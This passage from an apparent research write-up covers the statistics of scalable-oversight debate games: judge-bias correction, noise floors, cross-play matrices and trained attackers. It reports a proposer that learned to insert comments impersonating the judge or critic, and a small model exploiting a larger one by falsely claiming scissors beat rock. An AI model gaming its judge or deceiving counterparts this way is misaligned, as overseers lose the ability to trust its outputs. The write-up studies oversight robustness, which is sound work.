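Suppose a developer plays eight games on each of 98 questions, for 784 games in total. If all three variances are equal, the standard error is 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 points for 784 independent games. The 784 games therefore give the same precision as 235 independent ones.

The remedy is to treat the question as the unit of data. Clustered standard errors do this by including the covariance between scores on related items. Miller found that they were three times as large as the naive ones on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases.

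Kenton and colleagues had this problem when they compared peak accuracy with and without a critic. They estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent. The size of the error depends on how many attempts they made per question. If the true standard error were 1.8 times the naive one, as in the example above, the probability would fall to about 95%, which would still favour debate but much less decisively.

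The same reasoning applies to training runs. Playing a million games against one trained attacker measures that attacker very precisely, but gives little evidence of how well an attacker trained with another seed would do.

### Comparing players on the same questions

Shared questions help a developer compare two players. If two critics face the same proposer on the same questions, the developer can subtract one critic's result from the other's on each question and average the differences. Difficulty that affects both critics equally then cancels out. If they attack the same saved solutions, luck in the proposer's writing cancels out too.

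Testing both critics on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, especially when the critics' true win rates are highly correlated across questions. With equal variances and one game per question, detecting a five-point difference takes 1,568 questions if the critics face different ones. If they share questions, it takes about 1,310 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 1,100 at 0.9. At 0.9, nearly all the remaining noise comes from sampled text and votes, so a second game on an old question is almost as useful as a game on a new one.

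Checkpoints from one run are probably very similar in this sense. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, the noise from sampling answers was usually larger than the noise from choosing questions. In one example, Wang tracked two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the runs. Pairing gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

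Averaging results across checkpoints is risky when play might be cycling, because the average over a cycle can look like an equilibrium. Sampling more games from one checkpoint avoids this problem but takes more compute.

### When the judge's bias is part of the game

Much of the research on language-model judges treats disagreement between them as error. The full formula in *CyclicJudge* has a fourth term for how far the chosen judges differ from a reference panel, and adding questions or games doesn't reduce it. On MT-Bench, this term made up over 94% of the variance when one judge scored one answer per question. Zhu and colleagues therefore rotate several judges across the answers. Messing found that wherever a model did the judging, averaging over several judges reduced error more than any other single change.

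A convergence test should use the same frozen judge that the players trained against, with the same prompt and settings, and leave its verdicts uncorrected. Those verdicts are the players' payoffs, biases included. A panel of judges with different biases would define a different game, and could make players at equilibrium look exploitable.

The judge's bias becomes an error when the developer wants to know whether the proposer's answers are true. The judge's verdict is then an imperfect measure of truth, and the developer has to correct it using answers already known to be true or false. In mathematics with an answer key, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the developer can measure accuracy directly. Most tasks that motivate oversight games have no answer key, so people have to label some of the answers.

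### Correcting the judge against true labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical testing. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If a fraction $\theta$ of the answers are correct, the judge accepts a fraction

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

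Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected accuracy, where $\hat{p}$ is the measured acceptance rate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p}+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

If a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ accepts 60% of a proposer's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 50%. If it accepts 84%, the corrected accuracy is 90%. This judge overestimates the accuracy of proposers that are right less than 75% of the time and underestimates it for those that are right more often.

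The correction also magnifies noise. Dividing by 0.6 means that any error in the acceptance rate grows by two thirds. In addition, the developer has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from labelled answers. With $n$ judged games, and $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong answers in the labelled set, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

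For the judge above, the estimate of the proposer's accuracy from 784 games and 200 labels, half of them on correct answers, is 50%, give or take 11 points. Unlimited games would only reduce the margin to nine points, so the number of labels is the main limit on precision.

A developer could instead use the labels on the proposer's answers and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. By their formula, a judge that is equally reliable on correct and wrong answers has to be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case. They calculated the condition from each judge's own error rates, and none of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, met it. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

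### Error rates that change during training

The correction remains valid when the proposer's accuracy changes, but only if $q_0$ and $q_1$ stay the same. Training against a judge tends to change them. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through the run, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

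Suppose the judge's probability of rejecting a wrong answer falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in this way, while the proposer's accuracy stays at 50%. The judge now accepts 70% of answers. A developer using the old error rates would calculate an accuracy of 67% and wrongly report a 17-point improvement. The labels therefore have to come from games that use both the checkpoint and the critic under test, since the critic is meant to change which answers the judge accepts.

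Labels can also help interpret a successful attack. If the proposer is frozen and commits to its answer before the critic speaks, its accuracy is the same against every critic, so any fall in its win rate comes from the judge rejecting more wrong answers, more correct answers, or both. In the example with a 60% acceptance rate, correct answers account for 45 points and wrong ones for 15. A critic that got every wrong answer rejected and never misled the judge could lower the win rate by 15 points at most. If a trained critic lowered it to 35%, at least ten points of the drop would come from the judge rejecting more correct answers.

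### Small samples

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python package for evaluations with small samples. The package uses a different correction, prediction-powered inference. People label a random subset of the items, and the software estimates the judge's average error on that subset and subtracts it from the judge's average over all the items. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in the error estimate.

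Arawjo's main finding is that uncorrected tests can produce false positives even when a judge agrees closely with human raters. In simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but one simulated judge with an agreement of 0.81 (Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance) still produced false positives about 37% of the time. A small bias in favour of one condition is enough to cause a false positive, because it will look significant in a large sample.

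The same thing happened with real essays. Six judges together scored 860 essays on four topics and agreed substantially with human raters. The uncorrected scores showed a significant difference between topics ($p = 0.0002$), but the human scores for all the essays did not ($p = 0.47$). With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test also found no significant difference. Over 300 repetitions with different essays labelled, it gave a false positive 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

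Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, with 15 as the minimum. Adding the judge's scores is worthwhile if their squared correlation with the human scores is at least 0.4, which makes each label worth about one and a half. Below 0.2, they add almost nothing. In the essay example, 30 labels per topic were worth about 47. For a proposer that is right half the time, 47 labels would still leave a margin of error of 14 points, so this method can detect a large failure of honesty with a modest number of labels, but not a small decline between checkpoints.

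Arawjo also warns against bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, for fewer than 100 items. In a test with 20 items, the standard bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 88% of the time. For a single win rate from a small sample, evalstats uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula that remains reliable.

### The best of several noisy attackers

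Exploitability depends on the strongest attacker, so a developer will often train several and keep the one with the best score. That score is too high on average, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as strong. If $N$ attackers are equally strong, the expected exaggeration is

$$E[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_N)]\cdot\sigma,$$

where each $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\sigma$ is the standard error of one attacker's score.

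| Attackers tested | Exaggeration with 100 games each | Exaggeration with 400 games each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 4.7 points |

Testing the attackers on the same questions reduces these figures somewhat, because any luck in the choice of questions is shared. Exploitability is the sum of both players' gains, so choosing the best of five attackers in each role, with 400 games per attacker, would raise it by nearly six points even if no attacker had found a weakness.

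Messing uses this formula to measure how much a company could gain by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. With 27 versions and a single model as judge, the expected gain on a sample of Arena matches was 56 Elo points, enough to change the order of neighbouring models.

The solution is to play the winning attacker again, on new questions and with new votes, and report only the second score. Playing 400 games takes little compute compared with training the attacker. The second score is an unbiased estimate of what the chosen attacker achieves, so apart from sampling error, it is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve. The first score is not a reliable lower bound, because luck may have pushed it above what any attacker could achieve. A second score is also needed when choosing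 the best checkpoint from an attacker's training curve, and in best-of-N sampling when the verdict that selects a critique also scores it.

Kenton and colleagues' accuracy comparison also has this weakness. They used the same samples to find each run's peak and to estimate accuracy at that peak, which makes the peaks for both debate and the baseline look higher than they were. Because both are exaggerated, much of the exaggeration probably cancels out in the difference.

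### Measuring the noise floor

All these calculations assume that the developer has found every source of noise. The developer can check this directly by running the whole diagnostic while no model is learning. Guan and Hou (2026) did this in *When Debate Fails*, a study of prover-estimator debate that used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on long reading-comprehension questions. Stronger models checked the final subclaims several times and took a majority vote.

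Before training, they ran debates on 300 held-out questions without updating either player, and recorded the estimator's average error over each set of three debates. The error varied widely from one set to the next. In some sets the estimator failed to give a valid probability, and the error was recorded as zero, which looked like perfect calibration.

With training switched on, the estimator's error still fluctuated heavily. Its accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly moved from its starting policy. Without the control, a developer might have read the early dips in error as learning, or the later swings as cycling. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium may not be learnable by gradient-based training. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because it can't test the incentives if the prover barely changes. Their practical advice to measure and reduce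 the variation in the reward before training anything is more convincing.

Part of the swing came from the batch size. An average over three debates has ten times the standard error of an average over 300. A developer can run larger batches and compare the spread of their win rates with the variance formula's prediction. For example, 20 batches of 100 games between the same two frozen checkpoints, each game on a different question, should give win rates with a standard deviation of at most about five percentage points. With the 30-billion-parameter players and one vote per game, the test costs about $7. A much larger spread would mean that the games share a source of randomness that the formula omits, such as a judge whose behaviour changes from day to day.

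*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. In a cross-play matrix, a developer could enter one checkpoint twice under different names and see how far its two rows differ. In either test, invalid outputs need to be counted separately. Kenton and colleagues give a player −1 for a badly formatted response, so an attacker could look strong without making a successful argument if its opponent often breaks the format.

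## Cross-play on a sample of checkpoint pairs

A 20 × 20 cross-play matrix takes more compute than a short training run, so developers may want to fill in only part of it. Different failures appear in different cells, so the choice of cells matters. If the checkpoints are in training order, the cells on the diagonal are self-play. The cells next to the diagonal match each player with a slightly older or newer opponent, and the two corners farthest from it match the first checkpoint with the last.

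If both players keep improving, the proposer's win rate rises down each column, as newer proposers meet the same critic, and falls along each row, as the same proposer meets newer critics. If play is cycling, this pattern reverses at some distance from the diagonal, where old players start to beat new ones. If the critic has forgotten how to catch an old trick, the failure appears only in the cells that pair late critics with early proposers.

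| Cells played | Number | Games at 400 per cell | Cost | Share of a 100-step run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 400 | 160,000 | $413 | 151% |
| Band: opponents at most one checkpoint apart | 58 | 23,200 | $60 | 22% |
| Final proposer's row and final critic's column | 39 | 15,600 | $40 | 15% |
| Three reference critics and three reference proposers | 111 | 44,400 | $115 | 42% |
| Random 30% of cells, the rest estimated | 120 | 48,000 | $124 | 45% |

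The compute figures cover the debate between 30-billion-parameter players but not the judge. Adaptive sampling, which chooses each game based on earlier results, has no fixed number of games.

### A guarantee for the full matrix

In *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) give a simple guarantee for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The developer plays every cell

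$$N = \frac{8\ln(2mn/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

times and calculates the equilibrium of the measured matrix, which is usually a mixture that picks a checkpoint at random for each game. With probability at least $1-\delta$, neither player could then gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to any other saved checkpoint.

This formula assumes noise of unit scale. A game scored 0 or 1 has noise of at most half that scale, and the number of games needed is proportional to the square of the scale, so the 8 becomes a 2. For a 20 × 20 matrix with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each cell needs $2 \times \ln(16{,}000)/0.01$, or roughly 1,900 games. The whole matrix needs about 775,000 games, which would cost $2,000, about seven times as much as the training run.

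The proof requires every measured win rate to be within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true value at the same time. A mixture's payoff is a weighted average of win rates, so its error is also at most $\varepsilon/2$. At the measured equilibrium, neither player can improve their measured payoff by switching strategies. A switch's true gain is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, with up to $\varepsilon/2$ from error in the payoff before the switch and $\varepsilon/2$ from error in the payoff after it. The same reasoning limits the two players' combined gain to $\varepsilon$, so exploitability among the saved checkpoints is at most 0.1.

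The number of games per cell is high mainly because it grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, not because the estimates must cover all 400 cells at once. A single cell would need about 740 games for the same precision and confidence. No method avoids the $1/\varepsilon^2$ growth in the worst case, but some matrices need fewer games. Maiti and colleagues show that in a simple matching game with two options per player, the number of games needed to find strategies that achieve roughly the right value grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead. Their sharper results cover only games in which one player has two options, so they don't apply to 20 checkpoints a side.

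Playing only the 58-cell band takes 3% as many games as the guarantee requires, but it provides no comparable guarantee because the developer knows nothing about the other 342 cells.

### The band that Google DeepMind played

The most relevant use of a band is in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. A frozen Flash Lite judge scored a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that played both roles. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and the judge could solve about 67% of them itself. The players' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the run.

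The critic raised peak accuracy by two points, which closed about 45% of the gap to training on the true answers. It also kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, so accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak. This seems right, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The critic had to learn alongside the proposer, because frozen critics did no better than having no critic.

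Debate was more useful with a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues removed the judge's hidden reasoning and limited the judge to fewer than 50 words, letting the proposer rebut the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. In another test, they prompted the proposer to give wrong answers. It did at first, but training overrode the prompt and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak.

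They ran cross-play on the version with 100-word critiques. Each checkpoint played opponents from the same point in training, from 5% of training earlier and from 5% later. With 20 checkpoints at 5% intervals, this gives 20 cells on the diagonal and 19 on each side, or 58 in total. In these cells, the proposer stopped improving at about 40% of training and the critic at about 25%, with no clear cycling afterwards. Accuracy on held-out problems also levelled off at about 40% of training.

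### What a slow cycle would look like in the band

A simple model of cycling places both players' strategies on a circle and moves them round it at the same speed. When a proposer from time $s$ meets a critic from time $t$, its win rate is

$$u(s,t) = \frac{1}{2} + a\,\sin\frac{2\pi(s-t)}{T},$$

where $T$ is the length of a cycle and $a$ is the largest advantage either player can have. Self-play always gives 50%. A slightly newer player beats a slightly older opponent because it has had time to adapt, but once the gap exceeds half a cycle, the older one wins.

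The table shows how many percentage points the proposer's win rate is from 50% when the proposer is newer than the critic by a given share of training. The largest advantage is ten points. The last row shows players that improve steadily and never cycle.

| | 5% newer | 15% newer | 30% newer | 45% newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle lasting 10% of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle lasting 20% | +10 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
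| Cycle lasting 60% | +5 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Cycle lasting 120% | +2.6 | +7.1 | +10 | +7.1 |
| Steady progress | +2.6 | +7.7 | +15 | +22 |

A band of this width contains only the first column of results, where a slow cycle looks exactly like steady progress because the newer player wins slightly more often in both cases. Neighbouring checkpoints would show a reversal only if the cycle were shorter than 10% of training. A cycle of exactly 5% or 10% would be undetectable, because every checkpoint would record the players at the same point on the circle or at the opposite one.

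The lack of visible reversals in the DeepMind band is therefore weak evidence against cycling. The end of local progress is better evidence, because in a large, slow cycle newer players would have kept beating slightly older opponents until the end of the run, and after 40% they didn't do so consistently.

With 400 games per cell, the margin of error is five points, so a 2.6-point advantage would still not stand out from the noise in any one cell. Pooling the cells is much more sensitive. From 40% of training onwards, the band has 24 cells off the diagonal, and averaging the newer player's advantage over them gives a standard error of about half a point, which makes an advantage of 1.4 points reliably detectable. This pooled test would miss a cycle lasting 60% of training only if its largest advantage were below about three points, and one lasting 120% only if it were below about 5.5. With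 100 games per cell, those limits double. Kenton and colleagues judged the trend from a heatmap, which is less sensitive than a pooled test, so they could have missed larger cycles.

They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable. If each update moves the players a quarter as far, a cycle takes about four times as many steps, so it is more likely to be one of the slow cycles.

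The plateau in accuracy is some evidence against a cycle in which the proposer alternates between right and wrong answers, but accuracy could also plateau if the proposer were alternating between two ways of disguising the problems it cannot solve.

*R-Diverse* (2026) describes a similar problem in another kind of self-play, where one language model writes questions and another learns to solve them. The penalty for repetition applied only within a batch, so questions could cycle from one iteration to the next. Comparing new questions with all earlier ones discouraged this, and the solver kept improving for five iterations, whereas an earlier method usually stalled or got worse after three.

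The band cannot detect forgetting. It never pairs a critic from the end of training with a proposer from the first quarter, so the critic could have lost the ability to catch that proposer's mistakes without any of the 58 win rates changing.

### Fixed opponents from across the run

Playing every proposer against one fixed critic fills a column of the matrix. In the circle model, the cycle appears as a wave in that column, so a ten-point cycle lasting 60% of training would be easy to see with 20 cells and 8,000 games, which cost about $21. A few reference critics from different stages, and a few reference proposers, would also reveal much of the forgetting that a band can't show.

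*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) evaluated players trained in a badminton simulator against 30 fixed opponents, taken from evenly spaced points in training. Each pair played 200 rallies, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Later players usually beat earlier ones, but patches of the results matrix did not follow this order. Ding notes that a player can do well against recent opponents and still be vulnerable to an older style.

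Ding's training results are also a reason to be careful with plateaus. For the first three million steps, the players trained mainly against recent versions of themselves, and their ratings levelled off. When Ding switched to a wider range of past opponents, the ratings rose again until five or six million steps, on average over five seeds. The choice of opponents had therefore caused the first plateau, and the players could still improve. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained met only the current version of their opponent, so their plateau at 40% could have the same cause. Badminton players with small networks are a loose analogy for language models, but checking this with a few distant opponents would take little compute.

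Games against the reference opponents won't reveal a weakness that none of them exploits. These games also show little if the opponents are too weak. If every later proposer wins 98% of its games against a critic from the first few steps, that critic's column will look flat whether or not the proposers are still changing.

**Ratings** such as Elo could be used to fill in distant cells from a band, because the difference between two players' ratings predicts the win rate between them. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, tried this on a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Like a debate, this game has two different roles. They played 20 checkpoints of each role against each other, then left out the pairs that were far apart in training. Without those pairs,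 the generators' average win rates were no longer informative, but their ratings still tracked their improvement.

Ratings measure progress well but cannot detect a cycle. A single number for strength implies that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by more, which is false in rock-paper-scissors. Olsson and colleagues also point out that they left out some of the most informative games, those between early generators and late discriminators.

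**The final players** are the most useful references if the developer plans to deploy the last checkpoint. Write $A_{ij}$ for the win rate of proposer $i$ against critic $j$, with 20 of each. The most that the final pair could gain by switching to other saved checkpoints is

$$\max_i A_{i,20} - \min_j A_{20,j}.$$

This needs only the final critic's column and the final proposer's row, 39 cells in total. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, prove a related result for finding a single-cell equilibrium, with no mixing. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of games needed depends only on the entries in that cell's row and column.

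Measuring all 39 cells to within five points, with joint 95% confidence, takes about 57,000 games and costs $148, compared with $2,000 for the full matrix. With fewer games, the highest and lowest cells will look more extreme than they are, so the developer should replay those cells before reporting a result.

The row may matter more than the column if only the proposer will be deployed. Kenton and colleagues, for example, use the critic only for training and keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. A developer with the same plan could start by running the final proposer against all 20 critics, which would cost $21. The row and column measure only how exploitable the final pair is, so they can't show whether an earlier checkpoint would be safer to deploy.

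### Random cells and low-rank completion

Low-rank completion estimates the missing cells from a scattered sample. It assumes that $r$ numbers describe each proposer and $r$ numbers describe each critic, and that together they determine every win rate:

$$\ln\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{ij}} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} x_{ik}\, y_{jk}.$$

The smallest $r$ that works is the rank of the matrix on the left, whose entries are the log-odds of winning. Ratings are a special case with rank two. A small cycle on the circle model also has rank about two, because $\sin(s-t) = \sin s\cos t - \cos s\sin t$. Completion can therefore represent a cycle, which ratings cannot. Rank four is enough to represent both steady progress and one cycle.

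*Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2021) proves that on the order of $nr\log n$ cells are enough to rank $n$ agents well, where $r$ is the rank of the payoff matrix. On a selection of real games, the method needed 60% to 80% fewer cells than the full matrix. One of these was a full-rank matrix for 888 StarCraft II agents, which a rank-32 matrix approximated well. These savings are for payoffs measured without noise, so they would probably be smaller for debates.

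Completion also saves less on small matrices. A 20 × 20 matrix of rank $r$ has $r(40-r)$ free numbers, which is 76 for rank two and 144 for rank four. Even without noise, the sample must contain at least that many cells. A 30% sample has 120 cells, too few for the rank-four matrix needed to fit progress and a cycle together. The 58-cell band has too few even for rank two. With 100 checkpoints in each role, a rank-four matrix has 784 free numbers and 10,000 cells, so completion can save much more.

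In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) compared versions of completion on matches between ten simulated-soccer agents. Using log-odds generally gave more accurate rankings than using win rates or odds. They suggest completion when it isn't feasible for a developer to play every pair even once.

The main risk with completion is missing an isolated exception. Suppose one early critic learned the only objection that defeats the final proposer, and later critics lost it. That critic's result against the final proposer doesn't fit the general pattern, so completion will predict an ordinary win rate for the pair. If the sample contains 30% of the cells, there is a 70% chance that the developer never plays this pair.

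### Spending games where the ordering is unclear

Adaptive sampling spreads a few games across all the pairs, then plays more between those whose results are still uncertain. Debate researchers already use a simple version, the Swiss tournament, in which each round pairs players with similar records. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) recommends it because playing every debater against every other took too much compute. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) notes that a Swiss tournament reduces the number of matches among $N$ players from order $N^2$ to order $N \log N$. With 20 players, five rounds would take 50 matches, compared with 190 to play every pair once.

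A Swiss tournament ranks players, so it assumes they have an order. When the players beat each other in a cycle, no such order exists, and the final ranking depends on who happened to meet whom. The format suits a developer who wants the best debater from a set of prompts or models, but it is a poor test of convergence.

Rowland and colleagues designed a method that allows for cycles. It lists every pair of cells that differ in only one player, such as two proposers against the same critic. The goal is to find which cell in each pair has the higher win rate. Each cell has a confidence interval that shrinks with more games. When the intervals for a pair no longer overlap, the method removes that pair from the list, and it stops when the list is empty. The number of games needed in each cell grows roughly with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in win rate within any listed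 pair.

If two cells are exactly tied, their intervals may never separate, and Rowland and colleagues note that no adaptive method is certain to stop in that case. This is a serious problem for testing convergence, because converged checkpoints should be nearly tied. Even without exact ties, the strict versions of the method used their whole budget of 100,000 games on the ten soccer agents, which produced 900 comparisons. A 20 × 20 matrix has 7,600. When Rowland and colleagues required very high confidence, some versions used most of the budget on a few cells and made more mistakes overall.

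One remedy is to treat a comparison as settled once the intervals overlap by less than a chosen margin. In simulated games, this used about a tenth as many games and still got most comparisons right, though it gave up the guarantee. It also ensures the method stops, since two intervals narrower than the margin can't overlap by more than the margin.

With a margin of five points, each tied cell would still need about 1,500 games to make its 95% interval narrow enough. If the last 13 checkpoints of each role had converged, their 169 cells would take about 260,000 games, more than the full matrix at 400 games per cell. Adaptive sampling therefore saves the most games when the players are clearly still changing, while a fixed plan takes fewer games if they have converged.

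*Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) chooses games by how much they are likely to reveal about the final ranking, so it needn't settle comparisons that hardly affect it. The ranking comes from α-Rank, which models players repeatedly switching to better strategies and scores each strategy by how often they end up using it. The method starts from a statistical model of the whole matrix, and a developer could build into that model the assumption that neighbouring checkpoints get similar results. That assumption would avoid many games between near-identical players, but it makes isolated exceptions harder to find, as completion does.

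### Opponents that nobody has saved

No sampling plan can test an opponent that isn't in the matrix. Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, use the term "restricted game" for one in which each player picks a policy from a fixed list of existing policies and keeps it until the end. An equilibrium of the restricted game can be far from an equilibrium of the real one, where players can do things that no policy on the list does.

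Muller and colleagues study policy-space response oracles, a family of training methods that deals with this. In each round, the method finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to the policies on its list, trains a best response to that equilibrium and adds the new policy to the list. It stops only when the best response is already on the list, and they prove that the result is then an equilibrium of the full game. The proof requires an exact best response in every round, which nobody can find for a language model.

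Suppose every saved critic checks the algebra but none checks the assumptions. A proposer that hides its mistakes in the assumptions would beat all of them and appear unexploitable in the matrix. Critics from one training run are especially likely to share a gap like this because each one developed from the last, while critics from other runs may not share it. With four runs under the same rules, playing the four final proposers against the four final critics takes 16 cells and 6,400 games, which costs about $17.

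Other runs could still share the gap, particularly if they start from the same model. Cross-play therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and playing more games makes the measurement more precise without raising that bound. To raise it, the developer has to create an opponent specifically to exploit the player.

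## Training an attacker by reinforcement learning against a frozen player

Training a critic against a frozen proposer can produce the opponent that a cross-play matrix lacks. Timbers and colleagues use the term approximate exploitability for exploitability measured with a trained attacker in each role instead of a perfect one.

Suppose the frozen proposer $P$ normally faces critic $C$, and training produces a new critic $\hat{C}$. Then

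$$u(P,C) - u(P,\hat{C}) \;\le\; u(P,C) - \min_{C'} u(P,C').$$

The developer measures the left side, which is how much more the trained critic wins than the usual one. Nobody can directly measure the right side, the most that any critic could gain. If the proposer wins 60% of its games against its usual critic and 50% against the trained one, a critic can gain at least ten percentage points, and a better critic might gain thirty. The left side can be negative when training goes badly, but this is not evidence that the proposer is hard to beat.

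In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough for a computer to find the exact best response, neural-network attackers recovered between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. Timbers and colleagues also attacked deliberately bad players in a simplified version of no-limit poker. Their attacker recovered 99% against a player that moved at random, but only 69% against one that always called, although a person could spot that weakness within a few hands. A search method built for poker recovered 65% against the random player and 99% against the caller. Running both attacks would have given a much better bound than running either alone.

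These trained attackers could also consult the frozen player's policy while planning each move. A critic in a debate normally can't see how the proposer will respond, so it may well recover less.

### How hard the exploit was to find

A chess player that loses only to one clever line of play is much stronger than one that always resigns, but both have the same exploitability because a perfect opponent beats them every game. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs. When they let a Go program search longer before each move, their attacker still learned to beat it, but took much longer.

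*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a player's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games while using no more compute per move than the player does. Dividing this by the compute used to train the player gives a relative figure. Any successful attack puts an upper limit on the player's robustness, but no experiment can put a lower limit on it, because an untried method might need less compute. Measured exploitability is therefore too low and the measured compute for an attack is too high, so both measures make the player look more robust than it is.

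The best-known attacks of this kind are on KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an attacker using 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into ending the game while behind on points. After they blocked that trick, a second attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture it. Training this attacker took 14% of KataGo's training compute by their estimate, or 10% by a later estimate from Tseng and colleagues. Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so a rating based on games against ordinary opponents would have made them look too weak to threaten KataGo.

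The table lists attacks from the two papers. The search column gives roughly how many positions the frozen player examines before each move.

| Frozen player | Search per move | Attacker's share of the player's training compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
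| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| The same player, different attacker | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |

The 2023 and 2024 versions had trained on positions from earlier attacks, and they still lost to new ones.

These percentages don't transfer directly to debate, because KataGo learned Go from scratch, whereas a debater and its attacker both start from a pretrained model. If pretraining counts as part of the player's training, every attacker's compute is close to 0% of the player's. If only debate training counts, the 100-step critic in the debate between 30-billion-parameter players already uses 76% as much compute as the original run.

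The number of games is a better comparison. The two attackers that Wang and colleagues trained played about 92,000 and one million games, while the 100-step critic plays 51,200. The million games were less than 2% of the number KataGo had played in training, but they took a much larger share of the compute because the frozen player searched heavily in many of them. Games in debate training would likewise take more compute if the frozen player reasons at length.

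### A 7-billion-parameter attacker against a larger model

Language models may need far fewer games because they can already argue. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide some coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values the coins ten times as highly as the other player does. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. They earn the most in total if they are honest and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins.

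Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B with its reasoning effort set to low. After about 50 training steps, or 3,200 games, the small model began to exploit the large one. In one game it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Against GPT-5 nano, exploitation began after about 150 steps. Each run took about 56 hours on one H100 GPU, which would cost $140 at $2.50 an hour, and the GPT-5 nano run cost another $300 in fees.

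They then froze agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that encourages a player to cooperate with opponents who cooperate and punish those who don't. New attackers trained against these agents could not exploit them and learned to cooperate instead. Each attack took about 12 GPU-hours, a quarter of the time needed to train the agent it targeted.

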